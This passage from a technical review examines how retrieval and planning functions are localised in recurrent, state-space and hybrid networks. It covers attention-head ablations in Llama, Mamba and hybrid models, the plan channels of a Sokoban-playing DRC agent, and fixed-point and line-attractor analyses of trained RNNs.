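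Their main test used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They removed as many of the last layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, as they could without ruining its score. They then kept only one attention head in each of the last two remaining layers. This reduced model scored 66.3%. Removing either head lowered the score to between 24% and 26%, about the same as guessing, while the model's score on tests of general knowledge stayed at 39%.

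The collapse is so complete partly because the pruned model has no other heads in those layers that could compensate. In the full model, on a task with 20 key-value pairs, removing the gather head lowered accuracy from 85.6% to 76%, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62%. Both heads matter, but the full model has other ways to retrieve a value.

Retrieval was less concentrated in the recurrent models. The reduced Llama reached 98% of its MMLU score with one aggregate head. Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model trained to imitate Llama, needed two to reach 95%, and Falcon-Mamba needed four to reach 86%. The weights of the recurrent models' heads were also spread over neighbouring tokens instead of concentrated on the line breaks. When Bick and colleagues disabled 20 retrieval heads in the full Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU fell from 68.1% to 38.1%. Disabling 30 in Llamba-8B lowered it only from 60.7%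 to 58.1%, which they take as evidence that retrieval is spread across many weak heads.

The evidence for this sharing is mixed. In the smaller Llamba-3B, disabling ten heads lowered the MMLU score from 52.5% to 42.6%, but disabling twenty more lowered it by less than two further points. Tests other than MMLU are also inconclusive. On SWDE, which tests fact extraction from web pages, Llamba-8B scored only 20% with no heads disabled, compared with 91% for Llama, so it had little retrieval ability to lose.

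To test sufficiency, the researchers built a version of Llamba by training each layer separately to imitate the matching layer of Llama. It had most of Llama's general knowledge but scored only 33% on MMLU. Replacing layer 17 with Llama's original raised the score to 50%, while replacing other layers mostly had little effect or lowered it. Restoring just one attention head in layer 17 raised the score to 44%, and adding a second raised it to 50%. This is strong evidence that much of the missing ability belongs to a few heads, although half of the gap to Llama's 67% remained.

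Bick and colleagues contrast their result with Arora and colleagues' finding that Mamba retrieves directly, and they attribute the difference to the shallow models and synthetic tasks used in that work. The later discovery of induction inside Mamba's layer resolves most of the disagreement about the algorithm. The results still differ on where the algorithm runs, because Falcon-Mamba gathers and aggregates in separate layers. This may be because a convolution over four tokens can join a key to its neighbour but can't summarise a whole answer option. That explanation is incomplete, because Mamba with its convolution also solved the tree task in one layer, even though the distances in that task vary.

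### Removing attention from hybrids

Hybrid models make it easier to test how recall is divided, because researchers can disable one mechanism and keep the other. In Zamba2-7B, which is mostly Mamba-2, Bick and colleagues stopped nine attention heads from bringing information to the final token. They left the heads otherwise unchanged and every state-space layer intact. The general-knowledge score stayed at about 70%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, so the recurrent layers did not make up for the disabled heads.

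The number of heads that matter depends heavily on how researchers choose them. The team had selected the nine heads for their importance to MMLU. When it instead ranked heads by their importance to a synthetic key-value task, disabling the top ten lowered MMLU only from 65.1% to 63.0%, and disabling 60 lowered it to 36.2%. The same ten heads had a larger effect on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, where accuracy fell from 60.5% to 40.1%. Retrieval in this hybrid therefore does fail when a few attention heads are disabled, but different tasks depend on different heads.

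In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) infer "complete functional segregation" in hybrid models, with retrieval in attention and none in the recurrent layers. They tested Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two sizes of RecurrentGemma on finding one sentence hidden in up to 4,096 tokens of essays. With every attention head switched off while the models answered, accuracy was 0% in all three. Repeating the text and the question, which can help recurrent models, did not restore accuracy. Keeping about 15% of the heads was reportedly enough for near-perfect retrieval.

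The ablations show only that attention is necessary for retrieval. If retrieval needs both attention and some recurrent component, removing attention alone will also reduce it to zero. Testing whether the recurrent layers contribute requires intervening on them, and Michalak and Abreu intervened only on attention. They also hid the same sentence and asked the same question in all 100 prompts. The 15% threshold is also uncertain. It corresponds to five of the 32 heads in each of Jamba's attention layers, but elsewhere in the paper they describe Jamba's accuracy as dropping sharply to zero at six.

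Switching off all attention also lowered Jamba's MMLU score by about 42 points, compared with six points when five heads per layer remained. Scores on GLUE, a set of simpler language tasks, fell by less than ten points, which suggests that the damage wasn't general. Based on the work on gather and aggregate heads, MMLU scores may have fallen further because the model has to retrieve an answer before it can give its letter.

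Another of their experiments localises retrieval in time. In the smaller RecurrentGemma, hiding the sentence from attention only during the answer reduced accuracy from 50.3% to 3.7%. Switching attention off while the model read the prompt, and on again for the answer, gave 68.8%. This is oddly higher than the unmodified model's accuracy, so the exact figure may not mean much. But while attention was off, only the recurrent layers could move information between tokens. Any context that the sentence picked up during reading must have come through them, and attention could then use it during the answer. Switching attention off throughout would not reveal this possible role for the recurrent layers.

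In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) ranked the 512 attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B by how much removing each one hurt the model's key-value retrieval. They kept the highest-ranked heads, replaced the rest with recurrent heads, and trained the resulting model to imitate the original. A version with no attention heads retrieved the right value 13.2% of the time, while a version with ten, about 2% of the total, did so 99.0% of the time. Across five retrieval-heavy benchmarks, keeping the ten heads raised the average score from 49% to 95% of the original model's, while scores on general knowledge hardly changed. A second model, based on Qwen2.5-1.5B, gave similar results.

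The choice of attention heads mattered more than their number. A hybrid that kept all 128 heads in four evenly spaced layers reached only 89% of the original's retrieval average, while a different choice of four layers reached 98%. Each hybrid could adapt during training, so these comparisons are not ablations of a finished network. They show that ten well-chosen attention heads are enough for a model to learn retrieval, but they do not establish whether the recurrent heads learned to help.

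In a hybrid model with 20 attention heads and 492 recurrent heads, researchers ablated each head in turn. Accuracy on key-value retrieval fell below 70% for 11 of the attention heads and five of the recurrent heads. Attention heads were therefore far more likely to be critical, but some recurrent heads were critical too, and ablating one head at a time can miss recurrent heads that compensate for each other's loss.

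Results from hybrids with smaller recurrent states support the same conclusion. With the same 20 attention heads, reducing the state size from 64 to 8 lowered key-value retrieval from 99.3% to 90.0%, and reducing it to 4 lowered it to 72.6%. Scores on general knowledge barely changed. Bick and colleagues emphasise that the first reduction saves memory with little loss of performance. For localisation, the drop in retrieval matters more, because under complete segregation the size of the recurrent state should not affect retrieval. Patching what the five critical recurrent heads write to their state separately from what they read out could help explain the drop, by showing whether they prepare key-value pairs for attention to fetch or retrieve some values themselves.

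## A planning network taken apart: the Sokoban agent

Most recurrent networks, unlike state-space layers, have nonlinear updates, so they are a harder test of whether functions can be localised despite feedback. Probably the most detailed account of such a network is of an agent that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found where the agent stores its plans and worked out from its weights much of how it makes them.

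### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. The agent trained on levels with four boxes and four targets on 8 by 8 squares, surrounded by a wall. It learned by model-free reinforcement learning, that is, from rewards and without a built-in model of how each move changes the board.

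The agent uses the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) architecture, which Guez, Mirza and colleagues introduced in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They argued from behaviour that DRC agents plan, partly because the agents solve more levels when given extra time before their first move. Their best version, DRC(3,3), has three recurrent layers and runs all three in order three times before each move, which makes nine layers of computation per move. Each pass through the three layers is called a tick. At each tick, a layer receives an encoding of the board, its own output from the previous tick and the output of the layer below. The first layer receives the third layer's output from the previous tick in place of a lower layer's. The state also carries over from one move to the next.

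Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number for every square of the board. The layers compute with convolution kernels, small grids of weights that stay the same at every square. A 3 by 3 kernel combines the values at a square with those at its eight neighbours. Each layer also receives a pooled summary of its previous output, which lets some information cross the board in a single step.

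Let $h$ be a layer's output and $c$ an internal memory called the cell state. At each tick, the layer computes

$$c_{\text{new}} = i \odot j + f \odot c_{\text{old}}, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = \tanh(c_{\text{new}}) \odot o,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The network computes $f$, $i$, $j$ and $o$ by applying convolutions and then nonlinear functions to the layer's inputs, including its previous output. Information can therefore persist by two routes. It can stay in the cell state, whose update resembles a state-space model's, or it can pass from the old output through the nonlinear functions into the new one.

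The second route matters much more here. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its average at the first tick of every move, the solve rate fell by 21%. When they did the same to $h$, the agent solved no levels. This network's memory therefore depends mainly on nonlinear feedback, and methods that rely on a linear update would miss most of it.

### Plans laid out on the board

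Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and called 59 of them path channels, because these show where a box or the agent will move. Of the 59, 20 show future box pushes, 10 show the agent's moves, and 29 combine several directions. Each box or agent channel stands for one direction. For example, a strong activation at a square in a box-right channel means that a box on that square will move right.

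For example, take a part of the board with three rows and two columns. A box is at the top left, its target is at the bottom right, and the plan is to push the box right once and then down twice. In an idealised network, the two channels would contain

$$\text{box-right} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{box-down} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

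A reader can trace the plan by starting at the box and following whichever channel is active at each square. The bottom-right square is zero in both channels because the box stops there. In the real network, some channels use negative values to mark a push, and many are shifted by a square or two relative to the board.

The network has separate channels for moves up to about ten steps ahead and for later moves. This lets it plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times, which a single map per direction could not represent. Suppose one box will go right from a square and another will later go down from it. The short-term box-right channel suppresses the short-term box-down channel at that square, while a long-term channel stores the downward push. Once the first box has moved, the suppression ends and the downward push enters the short-term box-down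 channel. This function can be localised to particular channels and to a point in time.

Other channels turn the plan into a move. Agent channels copy the box plan one square over, because the agent has to stand behind a box to push it. Four "grid next action" channels then pick out the next move at the agent's square, and four "pooled next action" channels spread the result over the whole grid for the output layers to use.

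### How a plan grows

Kernels that detect objects on the board produce the first parts of a plan. These kernels activate path channels at a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading towards each target. The network then has to join these segments.

The network builds its plan with what Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, which extend a segment one square at a time. Suppose a box is at square 1 of an open row and its target is at square 6. The box must be pushed right from each of squares 1 to 5. The box activates square 1 of the box-right channel, and the target activates square 5, the last square from which the box must be pushed. One kernel extends the plan forward from the box to square 2, and another extends it backward from the target to square 4. Either kernel then fills in square 3. Working from both ends takes two rounds, while working from the box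 alone would take four. Other kernels let a path turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. These kernels have smaller weights, so paths tend to continue straight until something blocks them.

Negative signals at walls, boxes and targets stop the kernels from extending a path too far. The kernels can also carry a negative signal back along a path that has reached a dead end, which weakens that path and lets another take over. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this in 512 levels, using cases where part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. Making the negative value positive prevented the fading in 85% of cases for long-term channels but only 49% for short-term ones. They think the short-term figure is lower because some of those plans faded for other reasons, such as competition from a different path.

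That competition arises because short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at the same square. On a level with two equally good routes, a slight advantage for one normally grows until the other disappears. When the researchers removed the connections between the box-down and box-right channels, both routes stayed active.

The agent also tends to choose shorter routes, but no component appears to measure a route's length. It usually picks the short route because that route's two ends meet sooner. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly completed routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, and left each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter route two squares short, it chose the shorter one. The preference for short routes therefore results from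 the timing of the whole process and can't be assigned to a single channel.

### Erasing and rewriting the plan

To test whether the path channels store the plan, the researchers stopped selected channels from carrying information between moves. They replaced each channel's values from the previous move with values recomputed from that move's board alone. Doing this to all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because there are more path channels, the researchers also tested random sets of 37 of them. This lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, about four times the drop for the same number of other channels, so the network's memory depends more on the path channels.

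With memory removed from every path channel, the network still solved about 42% as many levels as before. It may be able to plan many levels from scratch at every move, or the other channels may retain part of the plan. The experiment also tests only the channels' memory. The agent can't choose a sensible move without the next-action channels, which belong to the group of 37, but they need little memory because the network recomputes them for each move.

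In a second experiment, the researchers tried to change the agent's next move by rewriting the channels. They compared the results with those of linear probes, which are classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. The group had used linear probes in an earlier study of the same network, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024).

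| What the researchers changed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Pooled next action channels | 99.7% |
| Grid next action channels | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent movement channels | 53.2% |
| Activations, using the box movement probe | 82.5% |
| Activations, using the agent movement probe | 20.7% |

The next-action channels score highest partly because they come last, so changing them shows little about how the network planned. The box channels are more informative. The agent channels score lower because they affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the experiment also included moves that push one.

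The test for success here is lenient, because it requires only that the agent could be made to take at least one of the alternative directions. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also measured how often the box probe produced one particular alternative, which was only 49.3% of the time. Many of the failures involved pushes that would have trapped a box. The 2025 paper gives only the lenient score for its channels, so their success under the stricter test is unknown.

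Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had found a representation that predicts behaviour but doesn't cause it. This conclusion is too strong for box movement, where the probe scored 82.5% and the channels 86.3%, with overlapping margins of error. The channels' advantage is much clearer for the agent's own movement.

Another test was to use the explanation to improve the network. The original agent solved a 20 by 20 version of one level but failed on a 40 by 40 version, because the plan faded after 10 to 15 squares. Strengthening the kernels made the plan reach further, and the agent solved the larger version. The paper's main text gives the strengthening factor as 1.4, but its appendix reports that 1.2 was enough and shows the network stuck in a loop at 1.4.

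A simplified calculation suggests why the larger factor might fail. If each extension keeps 85% of a signal, only 9% is left after 15 squares. Multiplying by 1.2 raises the 85% to 102%, so the signal lasts, but multiplying by 1.4 raises it to 119%, so the signal keeps growing and may overwhelm the negative signals that mark dead ends.

The result supports the explanation of why plans fade, but it is weaker evidence about which kernels are responsible, because the researchers scaled all the kernels that update the hidden state, including those outside the path channels. Scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well.

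Four more networks, trained from different random starts, developed similar channels. An automatic method found 28 to 36 planning channels in each, both short-term and long-term, compared with 38 in the original. All four had plan extension kernels, and most showed the clear pattern of competition between directions. Most circuits have not been replicated this well, but the evidence here is what the channels predict and the pattern of the weights. The published ablation and rewriting experiments cover only the original network.

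### What the earlier probes showed

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) had already found plans in a separately trained DRC(3,3). For each square, they trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes given only the 32 values at that square did almost as well as probes also given the values at its eight neighbours. The plan for a square was therefore stored at the matching position in the state, and it was present in all three layers.

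To test whether the agent used this information, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probes' directions to the state to make the agent take the long route. This succeeded in 90–99% of cases for the agent's path and 56–81% for a box's path, depending on the layer. Random directions of similar size succeeded in 28–34% of cases for the agent and 4–32% for boxes. The levels came from only 25 hand-made designs of each type, which the researchers rotated and reflected to make 200.

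They had to repeat part of the intervention at every move. The 2024 study suggests that the network would otherwise have corrected its plan. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually replaced it with a better one. The same kind of repair can make an ablation at a single time step misleading.

Bush and colleagues watched the decoded plans develop and concluded that the agent searches forward from boxes and backward from targets. The later work on kernels supports their conclusion and explains how the agent does this. It also localises the computation more precisely, to individual channels instead of directions that combine all 32. Single components are unusually easy to interpret in this network. In the 2024 study, sparse autoencoder features for the agent's moves matched those moves less closely than the best single channels did, by an average of 5.9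 points on a standard accuracy measure.

### How much the architecture helps

The architecture accounts for part of the tidiness. Every layer keeps a map of the board, and every kernel works the same way at every square. This design strongly encourages the network to store information about the top-left corner of the board in the top-left corner of the state, so researchers didn't have to discover that it was there. Bush and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed this kind of localisation when they designed their probes, and that it is unlikely to hold for every agent.

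The map may also affect what kind of plan the network learns. In this agent, plans are organised mainly by place, not by the number of moves ahead. Bush and colleagues searched for a plan in the form of a list of actions, such as left on the next move and up on the one after, but probes that read a layer's entire state did only slightly better than probes that read the board itself.

However, training rather than the architecture gave channels their directions, separated short-term from long-term plans and produced kernels that extend paths. A map also doesn't guarantee a clear result. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) to play Mini PacMan, another game on a grid, and at first found little sign of the same plan representation. Probes worked better when they predicted only the next 16 moves, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the plan was stored at single squares or spread over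 neighbouring ones.

In their tests on other Sokoban agents, a residual network without recurrence, which also keeps a map, represented plans square by square too. This suggests that the map matters more than recurrence for that kind of localisation. But repeating the same layers may spread a function across them while leaving it localised to squares. In DRC(3,3), all three layers held both box plans and agent plans. In DRC(9,1), which has nine layers and runs them once per move, clear box plans appeared only in layers 6 to 8 and clear agent plans only in layers 8 and 9. Changing box plans worked best at layer 6, even though probes could read them slightly better at layer 8. The comparison between the two networks is only suggestive, because they also differ in depth and length of training.

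The most useful comparison would be with a recurrent agent that has no map. Guez and colleagues trained one, a standard LSTM with three layers and three ticks. It solved 74% of test levels, compared with 99% for DRC(3,3), so it evidently learned a good deal about the game. If its plans were also in a small set of units, feedback would seem much less of an obstacle to localisation in general. Finding them only in combinations of many units would suggest that the DRC's tidy channels owe more to its map. Taufeeque and colleagues note that such a network might have learned a different algorithm.

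### Where the parts stop having separate jobs

The Sokoban agent is good evidence that nonlinear feedback need not spread every function over the whole network. Its channels affect one another continually, as neighbouring squares extend each other's paths, directions suppress each other, and the third layer feeds back into the first. Yet a box-right channel keeps the same meaning throughout, and researchers can change it with largely predictable results.

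Separate parts for the sub-tasks of planning are harder to find. The same activations store a route, help to extend it and help to determine whether the network chooses it. Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to a value function, an estimate of how good each action is. But in their 2024 study, they looked for a separate representation of each plan's value and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and then choose the one with the highest value. The information it stores can be assigned to channels, but it proposes, evaluates and chooses routes through repeated interactions among those channels. This kind of reciprocal causation is central to the dynamical-systems argument against decomposition.

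Some of the agent's behaviour has no identified representation. The agent often walks in a circle before touching a box, and the 2024 study found that its plans improve faster while it circles than at comparable times elsewhere. Giving it six extra steps to compute before its first move removed about 75% of the early circles, so most of them seem to give the network time to plan. But a probe for whether the agent was circling performed poorly. The circling may result from an unfinished plan, without any component dedicated to waiting.

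The explanation of the known parts is also less exact than it appears in the idealised diagrams. The clear pictures of plan extension kernels are averages over many kernels. Many individual kernels match the ideal pattern, but most only approximately, with the pattern shifted or an extra square or two.

Twenty-one channels, more than a fifth of the total, still have no label. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as not very useful, but the published experiments don't establish this. The 10.5% fall in the solve rate came from removing the memory of these channels and 16 labelled ones together, so we can't tell how much of it was due to the unlabelled channels. It also doesn't show what the unlabelled channels contribute within a single move.

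Some of the unlabelled channels may hold plans in a form that visual inspection missed. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activity from the current board and the future moves of the boxes and the agent. The average correlation was 0.40 for unlabelled channels, not far below the 0.48 for path channels that combine directions. When they used only the current board, the correlation for unlabelled channels fell to 0.16.

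The known mechanisms also leave some of the agent's choices unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. The mechanisms explain how the network finds a route for each box, but not when it switches between boxes. Moving the agent's starting position by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can change which plan the network chooses, even when the best route stays the same.

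## Fixed points and directions as the units of explanation

Researchers could interpret single channels in the Sokoban agent partly because every layer kept a map of the board. Most recurrent networks have no such map, and their individual units tend to look meaningless. Researchers who study these networks, many of them in computational neuroscience, therefore often start by treating the whole hidden state as a point moving through a space with one dimension per unit. They explain the network's behaviour by where the point comes to rest, how fast it gets there and which inputs push it elsewhere, and they turn to units and connections later, if at all.

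### Finding where the state comes to rest

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, set out the standard procedure, which has three steps:

1. Hold the input $x$ constant, often at zero, and search for states that the update $F$ hardly changes. The quantity to minimise is
$$q(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert F(h,x) - h\rVert^2 .$$
The search usually starts from many states that the network visits in normal use. If $q$ reaches zero, the state is a fixed point. If it stops at a small positive value, the state is a slow point, where the network lingers without quite stopping.
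2. At each solution $h^*$, compute the Jacobian $J$. A small displacement $\delta$ from $h^*$ becomes roughly $J\delta$ after one step and $J^2\delta$ after two.
3. Find the eigenvectors of $J$, the directions that it stretches, shrinks or reverses without turning. The factor for each direction is its eigenvalue $\lambda$, so a displacement along it is $\lambda^k$ times its original size after $k$ steps.

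The eigenvalues determine what the network retains near that point. A displacement along an eigenvector with $\lambda = 1$ persists, one with $\lambda = 0.5$ shrinks to 3% in five steps, and one with $\lambda = 1.1$ grows until the approximation fails. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair describes rotation in a plane. Their magnitude gives the growth or decay per step, and their angle gives the rotation per step, so with an angle of 36° the displacement returns to its original direction every ten steps.

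The journal version, *Opening the black box* (2013), applied the procedure to three trained networks. One stored three binary values, one generated a sine wave that depended on its input, and one computed a moving average of two points. In each case, the fixed and slow points and the linear dynamics around them were enough to infer the mechanism. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) still used the procedure. It searched for fixed points from six starting states for each of two rhythms and accepted one only when its measure of movement fell below $10^{-10}$.

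### A memory shared by two units

Two units are enough to show how this kind of explanation differs from a circuit. Let

$$h_t = W h_{t-1}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

At every step, the network sets both units to the average of their current values. If an input leaves the units at 3 and 1, both move to 2 and stay there. The network keeps their sum, 4, indefinitely but loses their difference in one step, because the direction $(1, 1)$ has eigenvalue 1 and the direction $(1, -1)$ has eigenvalue 0.

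If the second unit is held at zero, the first receives only half of its own previous value at each step, so it falls from 2 to 1, then 0.5, and after five steps to 0.06, about 3% of its starting value. Ablating the first unit has the same effect on the second. A researcher who ablated one unit at a time would correctly report that both are necessary for the memory. If the researcher instead patched a 6 from another run into the first unit and left the second at 2, both would settle at 4, halfway between the two runs, which would suggest that each unit holds half of the memory.

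These results are accurate, but the simplest description is that the network stores its memory as one number along the direction $(1, 1)$, rather than in either unit alone. Adding 1 to both units changes the memory permanently. Adding 1 to one unit and subtracting 1 from the other is a change of the same size, but its effect is gone one step later.

The contrast also depends on the coordinates. If the researcher describes the state by the sum $s$ and the difference $d$ instead of the two units, the update becomes $s_t = s_{t-1}$ and $d_t = 0$. One component now holds the memory, and the diagram's four equally strong connections reduce to a single loop. In a purely linear network, there is no reason to prefer either set of coordinates. Most trained networks, however, apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, which gives the units a special status. A direction in such a network may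 still involve only a few units or nearly all of them.

### Sentiment as movement along a line

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) found a similar memory in networks trained on real text. They trained four recurrent architectures to classify reviews as positive or negative, using three datasets ranging from 11,855 sentences to 500,000 reviews. Their main example is an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates, trained on Yelp reviews. Its individual units showed no obvious pattern, but two or three principal components explained about 90% of the variance in its state. Before training, the states spread over many more dimensions.

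The search found about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture. In the Yelp network, they lay along a nearly straight line aligned with the direction that the output layer reads. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end and words such as "bad" towards the other, while neutral words barely moved it. The state's position along the line therefore works as a running total of the evidence. Dynamical systems theorists call this a line attractor because the state returns to the line from nearby points but can rest anywhere on it.

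The eigenvalues also gave an estimate of how long the network remembers. A direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ has the time constant

$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right|,$$

which, for a direction that decays, is the number of words after which a displacement falls to about 37% of its size. The slowest direction had a time constant of around 1,000 words and the next two had about 100. The average review was about 175 words long. At the end of such a review, the slowest direction would still hold about 84% of a displacement caused by the first word, and the other two about 17%.

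The same calculation separates what the network writes from where it stores the result. Near a fixed point, the lasting effect of a word is approximately

$$r\,(\ell \cdot J_{\text{inp}}\,x),$$

where $J_{\text{inp}}\,x$ is the immediate push from the word, $\ell$ is the left eigenvector of the slowest direction, and $r$ is its right eigenvector. The left eigenvector determines how much of the push lasts, and the right eigenvector gives the direction in which it lasts. They need not be the same. Suppose one unit adds both units' previous values together and the other resets to zero at every step. The memory is then entirely in the first unit, but a push to either unit contributes to it. An ablation of the second unit would matter only if an input arrived through it, and only until the next step.

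The Jacobian comes from the network's own weights, so it can predict the effect of a small change to the network's state, which a correlation between activity and sentiment cannot. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also used the linear approximation to predict the next state at each step, and its error was low. They restricted most of the analysis to the slowest direction, though they acknowledge that several probably contribute to performance. They found the same mechanism across all four architectures and three datasets, which is much stronger evidence of generality than most circuits have. However, a linear system can add up positive and negative words well, so these results provide little evidence about networks whose tasks require them to switch between computations.

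### Task clusters and shared motifs

Networks trained on many tasks offer a way to connect state geometry to units. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019), in *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, trained single networks on 20 tasks involving working memory, decisions, categorisation and inhibition. For each unit and task, they measured how much its activity varied between stimuli. Units fell into clusters with similar profiles across tasks, and silencing a cluster mainly harmed performance on the tasks in which its units had been active.

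Some of that selectivity follows from how the clusters were defined. Silencing a unit that stays at zero throughout a task can't affect performance on that task. The more informative result is that the units formed clusters at all, and that these clusters corresponded to processes shared by several tasks.

Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, explained such sharing in terms of the state's dynamics. A dynamical motif is a recurring pattern of movement that performs a computation, such as an attractor that stores a value, a boundary that separates two decisions, or a rotation. They found that networks reused motifs across 15 tasks. For example, tasks that required memory of an angle used the same ring attractor. When the activation function allowed only positive values, clusters of units implemented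 the motifs, and lesioning a cluster caused deficits specific to its motif.

The condition about positive values matters for localisation because a unit that can't go below zero can be silent during one task and active in another. A network can therefore switch off a motif by pushing the units that implement it below their thresholds. If the activation function is symmetric around zero, a network gains less from keeping motifs in separate units and can implement them with different combinations of the same units. Whether a motif belongs to a cluster may therefore depend on the choice of activation function, which is unrelated to whether the network has feedback.

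### Kick neurons

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) traced their explanation from the shape of the state's path down to six units. Their networks received random noise and had to produce sequences with the same statistics as those of a hidden Markov model, whereas the networks in the time-resolved study had to infer such a model's hidden state. The main analysis used networks of 150 units with a 100-dimensional noise input. The target processes included chains of two to five states, a process in which any of three states could follow any other, and a cycle of four states.

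Torre and colleagues found that, without noise, the activity of their trained networks always fell to a single fixed point. With noise, it travelled round a closed orbit whose radius grew with the variance of the noise. The networks did not, as one might expect, build one attractor for each hidden state and use noise to move between them. In the network trained on the two-state process, the activity lingered in one region of the orbit, moved quickly to another, lingered there and moved back.

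To study this movement, they measured how many steps it took for the network's most likely output to change from each starting position. In the slow regions, this took more than eight steps. Each slow region had a "kick zone" at its edge, where the change took two to eight steps and the state was unstable in a few directions. Beyond the kick zone, the state reached the next slow region almost regardless of the noise. The noise therefore affects when a transition begins but has little effect on how it ends.

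Two triplets of neurons received strongly negative input in the slow regions, near-zero input in the kick zones and positive input during transitions. These neurons use the ReLU function, which outputs zero for any negative input, so in the kick zones a little extra noise can switch them on. Each triplet served transitions in one direction. Its members excited one another and inhibited the other triplet. Two larger populations, comprising about 70 neurons, accumulated the noise. Each excited one triplet and inhibited the other.

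Interventions supported this account. When Torre and colleagues silenced a triplet, or removed the noise reaching the population that drives it, the state stayed trapped in its current slow region. Doubling either the triplet's activity or the noise carried the state past its usual destination. Comparable changes to neurons outside the accumulating populations left the switching intact, which makes it less likely that just any disturbance would trap the state.

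The start of a transition is thus localised to a few neurons and a short period, in a network with no built-in division of labour. The timing is less localised because it depends on the much larger populations that accumulate noise. The interventions left the rest of the network running, so they test whether the triplets are necessary, not whether the proposed circuit is sufficient on its own. The detailed account covers the network for the two-state process, but similar orbits and slow regions appeared for the other processes, with several orbits joined together for the more complicated ones.

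Torre and colleagues note that linearising around the fixed point gives little insight into this network. Without noise, the network has only one fixed point, and a researcher who knew only this would not expect two states, an orbit or switching.

### Confining the nonlinearity to a few units

Another way to connect dynamics and components is to train networks in which only a few units can be nonlinear. Brenner and Koppe (2026), in *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, used networks with the update

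$$z_t = A z_{t-1} + W\,\Phi(z_{t-1}) + C s_t + b,$$

where $z_t$ is the state and $s_t$ the input. The function $\Phi$ applies ReLU to $P$ of the $M$ units and leaves the rest unchanged. When a ReLU unit is positive, it passes its value to the other units. When it is negative, it passes nothing, and the network behaves as if its outgoing connections in $W$ did not exist. Each combination of positive and negative units therefore gives a different linear system, and there are $2^P$ of these. With one nonlinear unit there are two, and a researcher can see exactly when the network moves from one to the other.

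Varying $P$ let Brenner and Koppe test which tasks need this switching, and classifying film reviews did not need it. A linear network performed about as well as one with 100 nonlinear units, and relied on a single slow direction that accounted for 98% of the variance in its state. This agrees with the earlier sentiment results, though strictly the linear network has one fixed point with very slow decay towards it instead of a line of fixed points. The two are hard to tell apart over the length of a review.

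The task of adding two marked numbers in a stream of random ones needed switching between linear regions. A linear version of the network provably can't solve it, whereas one nonlinear unit reduced the error by orders of magnitude. In a network with two such units, the state drifted slowly within one linear region until a marked number arrived. The state then crossed into another region, which shifted it onto a new path, and continued drifting. The nonlinear units controlled which numbers were added, while the linear dynamics kept the running total.

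Tasks in which the right response depends on context need a switch for a similar reason. In a linear network, the response to a stimulus $s$ under a context signal $c$ has the form $as + bc$. Changing $c$ shifts the response but can't reverse the effect of $s$, which is necessary when the right response is to go towards the stimulus in one context and away from it in another. Linear networks stayed at chance on two context tasks, one of which used recordings from rats or mice performing a sound-selection task. A single nonlinear unit was enough for near-perfect accuracy on both. These failures don't carry over directly to Mamba, whose update coefficients depend on the input and whose layers have nonlinear operations between them.

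In the hardest comparison, Brenner and Koppe trained networks on 11 tasks adapted from those used by Driscoll and colleagues. Linear networks solved two, and adding one nonlinear unit improved performance on nearly all the others. The network used the same boundary to separate the "towards" and "away" versions of several tasks, instead of a different boundary for each. With only 20 training examples per task, networks with one to eight nonlinear units did better than both linear and fully nonlinear ones. With 500 examples, the fully nonlinear networks did best, but they no longer shared boundaries between tasks. With 64 nonlinear units, each task used its own set of linear regions.

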